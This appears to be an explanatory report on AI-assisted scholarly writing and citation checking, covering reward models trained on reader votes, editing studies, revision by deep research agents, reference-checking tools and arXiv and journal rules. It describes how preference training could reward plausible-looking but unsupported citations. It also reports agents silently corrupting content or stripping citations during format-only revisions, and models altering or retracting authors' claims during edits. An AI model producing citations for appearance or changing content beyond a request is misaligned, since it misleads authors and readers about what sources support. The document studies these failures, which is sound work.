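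Opening the cited page can show whether it supports a claim, but not whether the claim is true. In another test, the researchers paired 15 true claims with 15 false ones and gave every claim a source that agreed with it. One false claim was that drivers must change their engine oil every 3,000 miles. As the share of false claims rose from none to all, the score from a standard citation check stayed at about 100%, because every source supported its claim. A score based on a search for independent evidence fell almost in proportion to the rise in false claims.

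### What models learn from these judgments

Preferences between answers also shape how models write, because developers use them in training:

1. People or AI judges choose between pairs of answers.
2. Developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, to predict those choices. A common form is P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).
3. They train the writing model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

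If judges never open a source and know nothing else about the subject, they can choose between answers only by what is visible, such as length, tone and how the citations look. Two answers that look equally good will win equally often, even if only one has real support, so the reward model has no basis for scoring them differently. If a plausible title earns the same reward as a source that supports the claim, training does not favor finding the source. If irrelevant citations also attract votes, training can favor adding them.

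Direct evidence supports parts of this argument. In Search Arena, votes correlated with irrelevant citations about as strongly as with supporting ones, and AI judges without access to sources barely changed their judgments when links were swapped. The correlations don't show that citations caused the votes, but Hou and colleagues point out that a model can learn to rely on a feature even if it did not cause anyone's preference.

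The last step is an inference, because none of these researchers trained a writing model on the votes and then measured whether its citations got worse. Miroyan and colleagues suggest using their data to train reward models, but they warn that the votes may diverge from factuality and propose combining them with objective measures. The agents rewarded only for correct final answers are a related case. They showed no detectable gain in citation faithfulness, but their reward was not based on anyone's preference.

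The SciArena votes suggest that preference training need not have this effect. The researchers who voted favoured supporting citations and penalized irrelevant ones, so a reward model trained on their choices could learn to favour real support. The incentive to look well supported therefore depends on who judges and what they can see. Hou and colleagues recommend giving AI judges access to the cited documents, and giving human judges clear criteria for citations and tools that bring up the key passages. Either change would help judges reward actual support, although they could still approve text that relies on an outdated or mistaken source.

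## What is polished prose worth, and what can polishing damage?

Clear prose helps readers check a claim as well as follow it. When AI-Q's orchestrator condensed exact software commands into advice about "managed capabilities", it left readers nothing specific to test. Plain wording can also expose weak reasoning. "An improvement in outcomes followed implementation of the tool" sounds like a finding. "Patients did better after the hospital bought the tool" makes the same claim, but a reader is more likely to ask whether patients elsewhere did better too. Fluent prose doesn't guarantee either benefit, because a smooth sentence can still be vague.

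### An experiment with edited papers

Feld, Lines and Ross (2023), in *Writing Matters*, had professional editors rework 30 papers by economics PhD students in New Zealand, few of whom were native English speakers. Two editors spent a total of six hours on each paper, mainly on the title, abstract and introduction, and the students checked that the edits had not changed the meaning. Thirty economists then each rated five original papers and five edited ones. They did not know about the editing, and none of them saw both versions of the same paper.

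The economists rated the edited versions 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. The gains were largest for the worst-written papers.

Editing that leaves the research unchanged can therefore change what experts think of it. The study had no independent measure of the papers' quality, so it can't show whether the economists' opinions became more accurate. They spent a median of 4.5 minutes on each paper, and better prose may have helped them find the contribution or just made a good impression.

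Feld and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment in which undergraduates understood rewritten abstracts better than the originals. This is more direct evidence that good prose has value of its own, although readers can understand an abstract without knowing whether its claims are true. But in a 1980 study by Armstrong, experts thought less of management papers with better-written conclusions. Clearer writing may have exposed weak arguments, or the experts may have taken difficult prose as a sign of learning. The study used only four papers, so the result could also be due to chance.

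### Writing in a second language

Publishing in English is harder for researchers who grew up with another language. According to *Science over language*, scientists from countries with low English proficiency need 51% more time than native speakers to write an article, and journals reject their papers for language reasons 2.6 times as often. In *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers*, Colombian biologists estimated their own extra work at about 97 hours per article. *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science* found that, among researchers who had published one paper in English, those from low-proficiency countries also needed a median of 90.8% more time than native speakers to read an English-language paper. Clear prose therefore helps these researchers as readers as well as authors.

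Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked at whether AI reduces the cost of writing. Their study, which *Science* published in December 2025, covers 2.1 million preprints posted on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN between January 2018 and June 2024. They identified AI use from the abstracts:

1. They recorded how often each word appeared in abstracts from before 2023.
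2. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite those abstracts and recorded the word frequencies in its versions.
3. They compared later abstracts with both patterns and flagged those that looked sufficiently like the rewritten ones.
4. They treated authors as AI adopters from their first flagged paper onward, and compared the change in their monthly output with that of similar authors who had no flagged papers.

The estimated increases in output after adoption were:

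| Authors | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Asian names, institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Caucasian names, institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

Names and institutions indicate someone's first language only roughly, but the pattern fits the idea that AI most helps people who find writing in English hardest. The size of the gains is less certain. Authors count as adopters only after posting a flagged paper, so those entering a productive period have more chances to be flagged, and some of the increase might have happened anyway.

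Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, examined 69,209 health informatics papers and found that those with signs of AI assistance more often had first authors based outside English-speaking countries. Unequal access to the best tools could still create new disadvantages for some of these researchers.

### Complex writing and the odds of publication

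More papers need not mean better ones. Kusumegi and colleagues therefore tested whether the style of a paper still signals its quality. They used the Flesch reading ease score:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The score's sign was flipped, so a higher score means more complex writing. Among papers with no sign of AI use, more complex writing went with better odds of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. AI-assisted papers were more complex on average, but among them, more complex writing went with worse odds. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, showed the same reversal.

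The result is weak evidence about good prose, because the score measures only the length of words and sentences. Changing "use" to "utilize" in a 20-word sentence adds two syllables, or 0.1 per word, and raises the complexity score by about 8.5 points without changing the meaning. Feld and colleagues told their editors to make the opposite change, so their improved papers may well have scored as less complex.

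Readers can also judge a more complex text to be clearer. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language-technology papers. The revised passages used longer and more difficult words. Twenty experts in the field compared 200 pairs of passages on a scale from −2 to 2. On average, they favoured the AI versions by 0.44 points for clarity and 0.08 for trustworthiness, and the difference in trustworthiness was not statistically significant.

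A single complexity score can also combine opposite trends, because longer words raise it and shorter sentences lower it. In *Large language models reshape the language of science*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT polish 1,000 abstracts, which made the vocabulary more sophisticated and the sentence structure simpler. But Kusumegi and colleagues found the same reversal using syllables per word alone, so combining word and sentence length doesn't explain it.

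Publication by June 2024 is a rough measure of quality. A preprint posted that spring had at most a few months to get through peer review, although the result held when the researchers controlled for the month of posting. The conference scores avoid the timing problem, but the experiment with edited papers shows that the writing itself can sway expert ratings. Some reviewers may also have marked papers down because they suspected AI had written them.

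The study also doesn't show that complex AI prose causes rejection. Authors with weaker research or less time may have let the model write more of the paper, so their prose could have been more complex and their papers less likely to be accepted without one causing the other. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. But reviewers were harder on these papers, so on average the language doesn't seem to have misled them. It could still slow down editors who once used polished writing as a quick sign of a careful author.

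In Feng and colleagues' sample of health informatics papers, AI-assisted papers received no fewer citations in their first 24 months than other papers from the same period, and they appeared in journals with higher impact factors. Citations measure attention more than quality, but these results are some evidence against a general collapse in standards.

All the preprints in Kusumegi and colleagues' study predate deep research agents, and the detector was trained to recognize GPT-3.5's writing. Newer models could strengthen or reverse the pattern. Papers written without LLMs are also becoming harder to find for comparison, as the title of *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) indicates.

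### A wider range of references

After adopting AI, authors cited 11.9% more books, although the effect on books was not statistically significant in SSRN. Their references were also 0.379 years more recent and slightly less cited by others. Some researchers had speculated that AI would concentrate attention on famous papers. Invented works are unlikely to explain the results, because the study's researchers linked the references to records in two citation databases.

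Zhao and colleagues' audit found that the real references in papers that also contained fabricated ones were skewed towards prominent authors. Both findings can be true, since the audit examined the standing of the cited authors, while this study examined how often others had cited the works themselves.

AI search may explain part of the change. Kusumegi and colleagues analysed 246 million visits to arXiv around February 2023, when Microsoft launched a GPT-4 chatbot in its Bing search engine. After the launch, visitors from Bing opened books 26.3% more often and chose newer, less-cited papers, compared with visitors from Google. This benefit comes from retrieval, not from polished prose. Feng and colleagues point out that a broader reference list may also contain more works that have little to do with the argument. Neither study checked whether the cited works supported the sentences that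 cited them.

### When a copy-edit changes the claim

*From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance* (2026) points out that hedges such as "may" and "suggests" can be part of a claim. Removing them can therefore change a paper's content, although the case for polishing assumes that a tool can improve the style alone. The guideline for the economics papers told editors to remove hedging, but warned that some statements need qualification. The students in that experiment could restore any qualification they needed.

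In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) show what can happen without such a check. They had three small, older models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready". In a grammar edit, Claude Haiku changed the first part to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America is not ready, although the first part now supported the opposite conclusion.

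Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning across all the essays by converting each draft and revision into vectors and comparing them. They report large shifts even for grammar edits, but the prompts behind their main results also included an expert's comments on the essay, some of them about its claims and evidence. Without those comments, the average shift for grammar edits fell from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini. About two-thirds of the shift seems to come from the comments. The measure also doesn't distinguish a reversed conclusion from a harmless paraphrase.

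Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, ran a test closer to scholarly editing, using current models and 77 paragraphs from computer science papers written before ChatGPT. When asked only to polish, the models added almost no new doubts or limits, and they softened 3% to 11% of the original claims. When asked to make the paragraph hold up under review or to answer reviewers' likely concerns, they softened 14% to 33%.

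GPT-6 Astra went further and sometimes retracted claims. In one paper, readability scores had confirmed that summaries from the journal *eLife* simplified their articles more. The model, which was given only one paragraph, wrote that "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

However, most of its retractions were justified. Two PhD students compared a sample of its changes with the full papers. Of the 18 changes that both called retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary. The qualifications that models added were less useful, as both students judged 36 of 60 redundant.

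Asking a model to prepare text for review can correct overstatement, which models often introduce when they summarize research, but it also lets the model change the author's conclusions. AI reviewers in Liao and colleagues' study scored the review-ready versions higher than the merely polished ones, while four human readers found Astra's versions harder to read.

### What breaks when an agent revises a report

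A model can do more damage in a longer document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, asked 19 models to make an edit and then undo it, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and merging it again. A perfect model would return the original document. After 20 steps, three leading models of early 2026 had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Few of the documents were scholarly, and restructuring a ledger is harder than polishing a paragraph. In Liao and colleagues' test, three rounds of polishing retracted almost none of the claims.

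Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested revision by five deep research agents. Each agent wrote a report and received simulated feedback, and a language model scored both versions against experts' lists of what the report should cover. The researchers measured how much of the earlier content suffered:

break rate = covered points that scored lower after revision / points covered before revision

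The agents followed most requests, but their break rates, averaged over the kinds of feedback, ranged from 16% to 28%. Requests to change only the format, such as by using bullet points or adding a short summary at the top, are the most informative because they give an agent no reason to change the content. The last column gives the change, across three sets of questions, in the share of cited claims that their sources supported.

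| Agent | Format requests followed | Break rate | Change in support, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 98.5% | 14.8% | −19.9 to −8.8 |
| Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research | 85.5% | 27.8% | −35.9 to −30.0 |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 91.1% | 23.9% | −5.1 to −1.4 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 94.3% | 23.2% | not measured |
| DR Tulu | 94.9% | 14.0% | −5.7 to +1.0 |

Inconsistent grading could explain some of the breaks, since the rate counts every fall in a score and ignores rises. But every agent's overall coverage also fell after format requests, by 1.0 to 16.2 points, and random grading errors would raise some scores as well as lower others.

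When Chen and colleagues simply asked Sonar to reflect on its report and revise it, 68% of the new versions had no citations. Miletić and Falk note that GPT-3.5 also often removed references when they asked it to improve short passages.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One turned the feedback into a step-by-step editing plan, and the other gave the revision to a separate model. For requests for new content, using a separate model cut OpenAI Deep Research's break rate from 29.6% to 10.7%. But the share of its cited claims that had support fell by 30.4 points, compared with 22.2 without the separate model. These agents use older models, and a small extra test with a stronger model left the effect of model size unclear. Until newer agents do better, a report that passed a citation check needs another after revision, even if the user asked only for bullet points.

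## Which checks catch which errors?

No single check catches every kind of error in an AI-written text. The ratings below are judgments based on what each check compares. A missing source is a work the text should have cited but did not. An inherited mistake is an error in the cited source.

| Check | Fabricated reference | Wrong paper | Overstated claim | Missing source | Inherited mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
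| Database lookup | Usually | Only if the details conflict | No | No | No |
| Exact matching of quotations | Flags it, along with works it cannot open | Often | No | No | No |
| Passage-level support checking | Flags it, along with works it cannot open | Usually | Sometimes | Not if it reads only sentences with citations | Only if it goes back to the original work |
| Search for contrary evidence | No | No | Often | Finds omitted studies that disagree | Sometimes |
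| Expert reading | If the expert looks it up | If the expert opens the source | Often | Often | Best chance |

### Looking references up

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that reads the reference list from a PDF and splits each entry into title, authors, venue, year and identifier. It looks for a match among references it has already verified, then on the web, and then in scholarly sources such as Google Scholar. A reference passes only if its details agree with the record, though the checker tolerates some variants, such as a preprint that later appeared in a journal.

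CiteAudit and several other checkers were tested on references from real papers. Some of the bad references gave wrong details for real works, and others cited works that do not exist.

| Checker | Bad references caught, of 467 | Valid references wrongly flagged, of 2,889 |
|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit | 444 (95%) | 149 (5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 366 (78%) | 1,379 (48%) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 351 (75%) | 412 (14%) |
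| GPTZero, a commercial tool | 338 (72%) | 1,358 (47%) |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 valid references in an easier test, which used clean entries from bibliographic databases. References in real papers have abbreviations, gaps and typos, so a good score on clean entries is a poor guide to how often a checker will wrongly flag honest authors' references.

*Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) adds a third verdict, "uncertain", for cases that the evidence cannot settle, such as an author's nickname or a blog post. Its program, CiteTracer, was tested on 957 references that conference chairs had judged fabricated, and classed 929 as hallucinated and 28 as uncertain. That set contained no valid references, so the test could not measure false alarms. In a separate test on constructed references, CiteTracer classed 3.3% of the valid ones as hallucinated when given structured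 data and 6.8% when reading from a PDF.

### Why a flag needs human review

Even a very low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when almost all references are valid. If a program wrongly flags one valid reference in 10,000, then checking 97 million, about as many as the audit of biomedical papers covered, gives:

97,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 9,700 false alarms

That audit identified 4,046 fabricated references. If the program caught all of them, only 29% of its flags would be correct:

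4,046 / (4,046 + 9,700) = 0.29

At CiteAudit's false-alarm rate of 5%, the audit would have raised about five million false alarms. It raised far fewer because it flagged a reference only after several tests had failed. Its precision of 91% implies about 360, or one for every 270,000 references.

At CiteAudit's false-positive rate, a paper with 40 valid references would get two false flags on average. If the errors were independent, 88% of such papers would get at least one, so a journal that automatically rejected flagged papers would reject most honest authors. An editor can instead look up two flagged references by hand in a few minutes.

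Li and colleagues advise manual verification before any editorial decision. They also warn against treating a bibliographic error as evidence of misconduct, because a program cannot distinguish an invented title from a badly copied one.

### Keeping the model away from the record

Another approach is to prevent the model from writing bibliographic details at all. Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, built such a system for DBLP, a catalogue of computer science publications:

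1. A researcher writes an informal citation, such as "Devlin paper from 2018".
2. The model searches DBLP and chooses a matching record.
3. The model passes the record's key to a separate program, which fetches the entry directly from DBLP. The program changes only the label that the researcher's document uses for the reference.
4. The program saves the entries in a file and tells the model only where the file is.

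The model never handles the final text of the entry, so it cannot alter a name or invent a page number. Szeider tested the design with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 deliberately vague citations, in three experiments. The figures are averages:

| Result | Web search only | DBLP search, model writes the entry | DBLP search, program exports the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
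| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Incomplete details | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

False details disappeared in both versions with DBLP search, so that improvement came from using the database. Direct export also made the entries more complete, because the model often left out a DOI or page numbers when it wrote them itself.

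Neither version greatly reduced how often the model chose the wrong paper. A request like "Chaki ieee25" can match several records, and the model had to choose one without asking the user. If it chose the wrong record, the export still produced an error-free entry for that record.

Some academic search tools appear to use a related safeguard. According to Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, the system can label each record it retrieves, have the model cite those labels, and use a script to reject any label that is not in the retrieved set.

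Tay ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a database checker. The checker flagged seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real works with missing DOIs, altered titles or similar defects. The safeguard still depends on the index, because the script will accept any fake record the index contains.

### Checking the passage

A lookup would not catch the wrong-paper citations that Jeong found, or even citations to papers that contradict the claim. *MagTrace* (2026) tests how well AI systems report the magnetic order of materials. In that test, a model without search cited 122 papers whose abstracts were available, and in 21 cases (17%) the abstract contradicted the claim. The rates for two systems with search were 5% and 7%.

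Exact matching of quotations is the simplest check that opens the source. A program looks for the quoted words in the source, ignoring trivial differences in formatting. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this check when a language model selects evidence from a paper. If the model's sentence is not identical to one in the paper, the program looks for a partial match and, if that fails, for a sentence that shares most of its words. Fewer than 0.1% of the model's sentences failed all three steps.

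An AI tool can quote a source exactly and still misjudge it. In the Spanish plume test, all of Codex's quotations were exact, but it labelled most passing mentions as substantial discussions.

Support checkers try to judge the claim itself. Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz (2026), in *RefVerifier*, present one for peer reviewers:

1. It extracts every sentence that has a citation and works out which part of the sentence each citation covers.
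2. It confirms that the reference exists and searches for a free copy of the full text.
3. A language model reads the cited paper and picks out the relevant passages.
4. The model returns one of four verdicts: supported, partially supported, not supported, or not enough information.

In a test on eight manuscripts, RefVerifier's verdict matched a human annotator's for 71% of 145 citations. The annotator seems to have judged 118 of them supported, so a program that always answered "supported" would have done better, at 81%. RefVerifier's most common error was to call a supported claim only partially supported, which wastes a reviewer's time but does less harm than approving a bad citation.

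The checker also could not get the full text of many papers. It found full text for 57.6% of 992 references, including 86% of those in computer science but only 35% of those in biomedicine. When a publisher's site showed only the first pages of a paper, the tool sometimes returned "not supported" instead of reporting that it could not read the rest. Abstracts are a poor substitute for full text. *SemanticCite* (2025) points out that they rarely include the conditions and limitations that a claim may have left out.

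He et al. tested 18 classifiers on citations in information science, using the labels "accurate", "minor error" and "major error". Overstated claims counted as minor errors. The top macro F1 score was 0.69 with fully automatic input and 0.75 when people had prepared the claims and evidence. Macro F1 gives the three labels equal weight, so a classifier cannot score well by calling every citation accurate.

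The choice of passages affected the scores more than the wording of the claim did. The nine smaller classifiers that He and colleagues trained averaged 0.55 with both the best automatically selected passages and passages chosen by experts. They averaged 0.43 to 0.44 with four other ways of selecting evidence, including using only the abstract. A support checker therefore also needs good retrieval.

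He and colleagues improved retrieval by first rewriting the claim to leave out anything the source was not expected to support. This could also hide an overstatement, because the checker will never test an author's generalization if the rewriting removes it as a separate comment.

The method costs about 1.2 cents per citation, or roughly 50 cents for a paper with 40. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) limits costs by checking at most ten of a paper's most important cited statements. It downloads the cited works from arXiv, so it cannot test a claim whose source isn't there.

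### Contrary evidence and inherited mistakes

A support checker examines only the work cited for a claim, and SmoothScore examines only the works that a report cites, so neither can find a study that the author left out. Finding one requires a new literature search, which has the same problems of recall and access as the original search.

Mistakes inherited from a cited source are even harder to catch. He and colleagues mention a 1980 letter by Porter and Jick in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which many later articles cited as evidence that opioids carry a low risk of addiction. A support checker could catch the error in a review that cites the letter itself, but not in one that cites one of those later articles.

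Searching for other sources may even reinforce the error. Mocan and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Greenberg, who traced an unfounded claim about muscle damage through a network of 242 papers. The claim had gained authority through repeated citation. A program that counted agreeing papers would have found many. An expert who follows the citations back has a better chance of finding the error, but this takes time. Mocan and colleagues note that peer reviewers rarely check whether cited sources support a manuscript's claims.

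### One row of a claim table

Authors can make expert checking faster by recording the evidence for each important claim as they write. A row for the RefVerifier result might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a small test, RefVerifier's verdicts matched a human annotator's for 71% of citations. |
| Source | Mocan and colleagues, *RefVerifier* |
| Page | 1 |
| Exact passage | "with eight manuscripts, RefVerifier achieves a verdict accuracy of 71%" |
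| Contrary source | Section 6 of the same paper: one annotator, eight manuscripts and few unsupported claims |
| Strength | Weak: a small test by the tool's developers |

A second reader can look up the paper, search page 1 for the passage and compare it with the claim. Section 6 explains why the claim includes the words "in a small test" and "a human annotator's". The check should take a few minutes.

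The row would also let the second reader catch an overstatement without reading the whole paper. Suppose the author had written that RefVerifier catches 71% of unsupported citations. The source, page and quotation would still be correct, but the quoted passage gives 71% as the accuracy of all the verdicts, and most of the citations in the test were sound.

The row doesn't show how thoroughly the author looked for contrary sources. Recording the search terms and date would let the second reader repeat the search. The row also can't prove that the author read the passage before writing the claim, since a model could fill in the table afterwards.

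### What the rules cover

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. The rule requires "incontrovertible evidence". His examples, reported by 404 Media, are hallucinated references, comments the model left in the text, and instructions to fill in real data. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm each ban and authors can appeal.

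Dietterich said that authors would afterwards need acceptance at a peer-reviewed venue before submitting again. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder requirement to the CERN Courier (2026), which applies in some cases and usually ends after three accepted papers.

Other arXiv rules limit the volume of submissions. Since late 2025, arXiv's computer science section has accepted review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted them. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter in any field can post only two new papers a month. Boboris (2026) announced this limit in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calling it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around the limit by having different co-authors submit.

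The machine-learning conference ICLR rejected 647 submissions to its 2026 meeting without peer review because they contained fabricated references. Li and colleagues report that two other computing conferences, ICML and ACM CCS, have announced similar policies.

The Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* goes further. ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, reported in October 2026 that the journal's definition of fabricated references includes:

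- works that do not exist;
- real works that an author deliberately misrepresents to support an argument;
- long lists of works that the author has not read;
- second-hand citations that the author presents as direct ones.

The journal will reject or retract affected papers and bar all their authors for three to five years, or permanently in some cases. The history journal *Shilin* also bans AI-generated references that authors have not verified, but the reported wording does not mention real works cited for claims they do not support.

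Of these rules, the one from *Science Technology and Engineering* most clearly covers more than whether a source exists. Its ban on disguised second-hand citations could catch some errors copied from other papers, because it gives authors a reason to open the original work. But its provision on misrepresentation requires intent, so it wouldn't cover an author who misrepresented a source by trusting a model's plausible summary.

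arXiv's policy makes authors responsible for misleading content and incorrect references too. In practice, its standard of proof favours errors that are obvious on the page, and a real paper that fails to support a claim rarely is. The rule on review articles leaves that check to peer reviewers, who seldom make it.

### Is there evidence that the rules work?

The ICLR rejections show that a conference can enforce a rule against fabricated references, but not whether authors now invent fewer of them or just avoid detection better. Research-integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Sigurðsson also told the CERN Courier that checking tools don't stay useful for long, because AI models improve and users adapt.

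Submissions have not yet visibly fallen under the limit. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives 42,000 for October, the first month under the limit. That is a rise of 4%, close to the average of 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is little evidence, and growth might have been faster without the limit.

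A better test of arXiv's ban would measure unmatched references before and after May 2026, as Zhao and colleagues did for earlier years, and compare arXiv with archives that had not changed their rules. Testing the rule at *Science Technology and Engineering* would be harder, because someone would have to read a sample of its articles alongside the works they cite.
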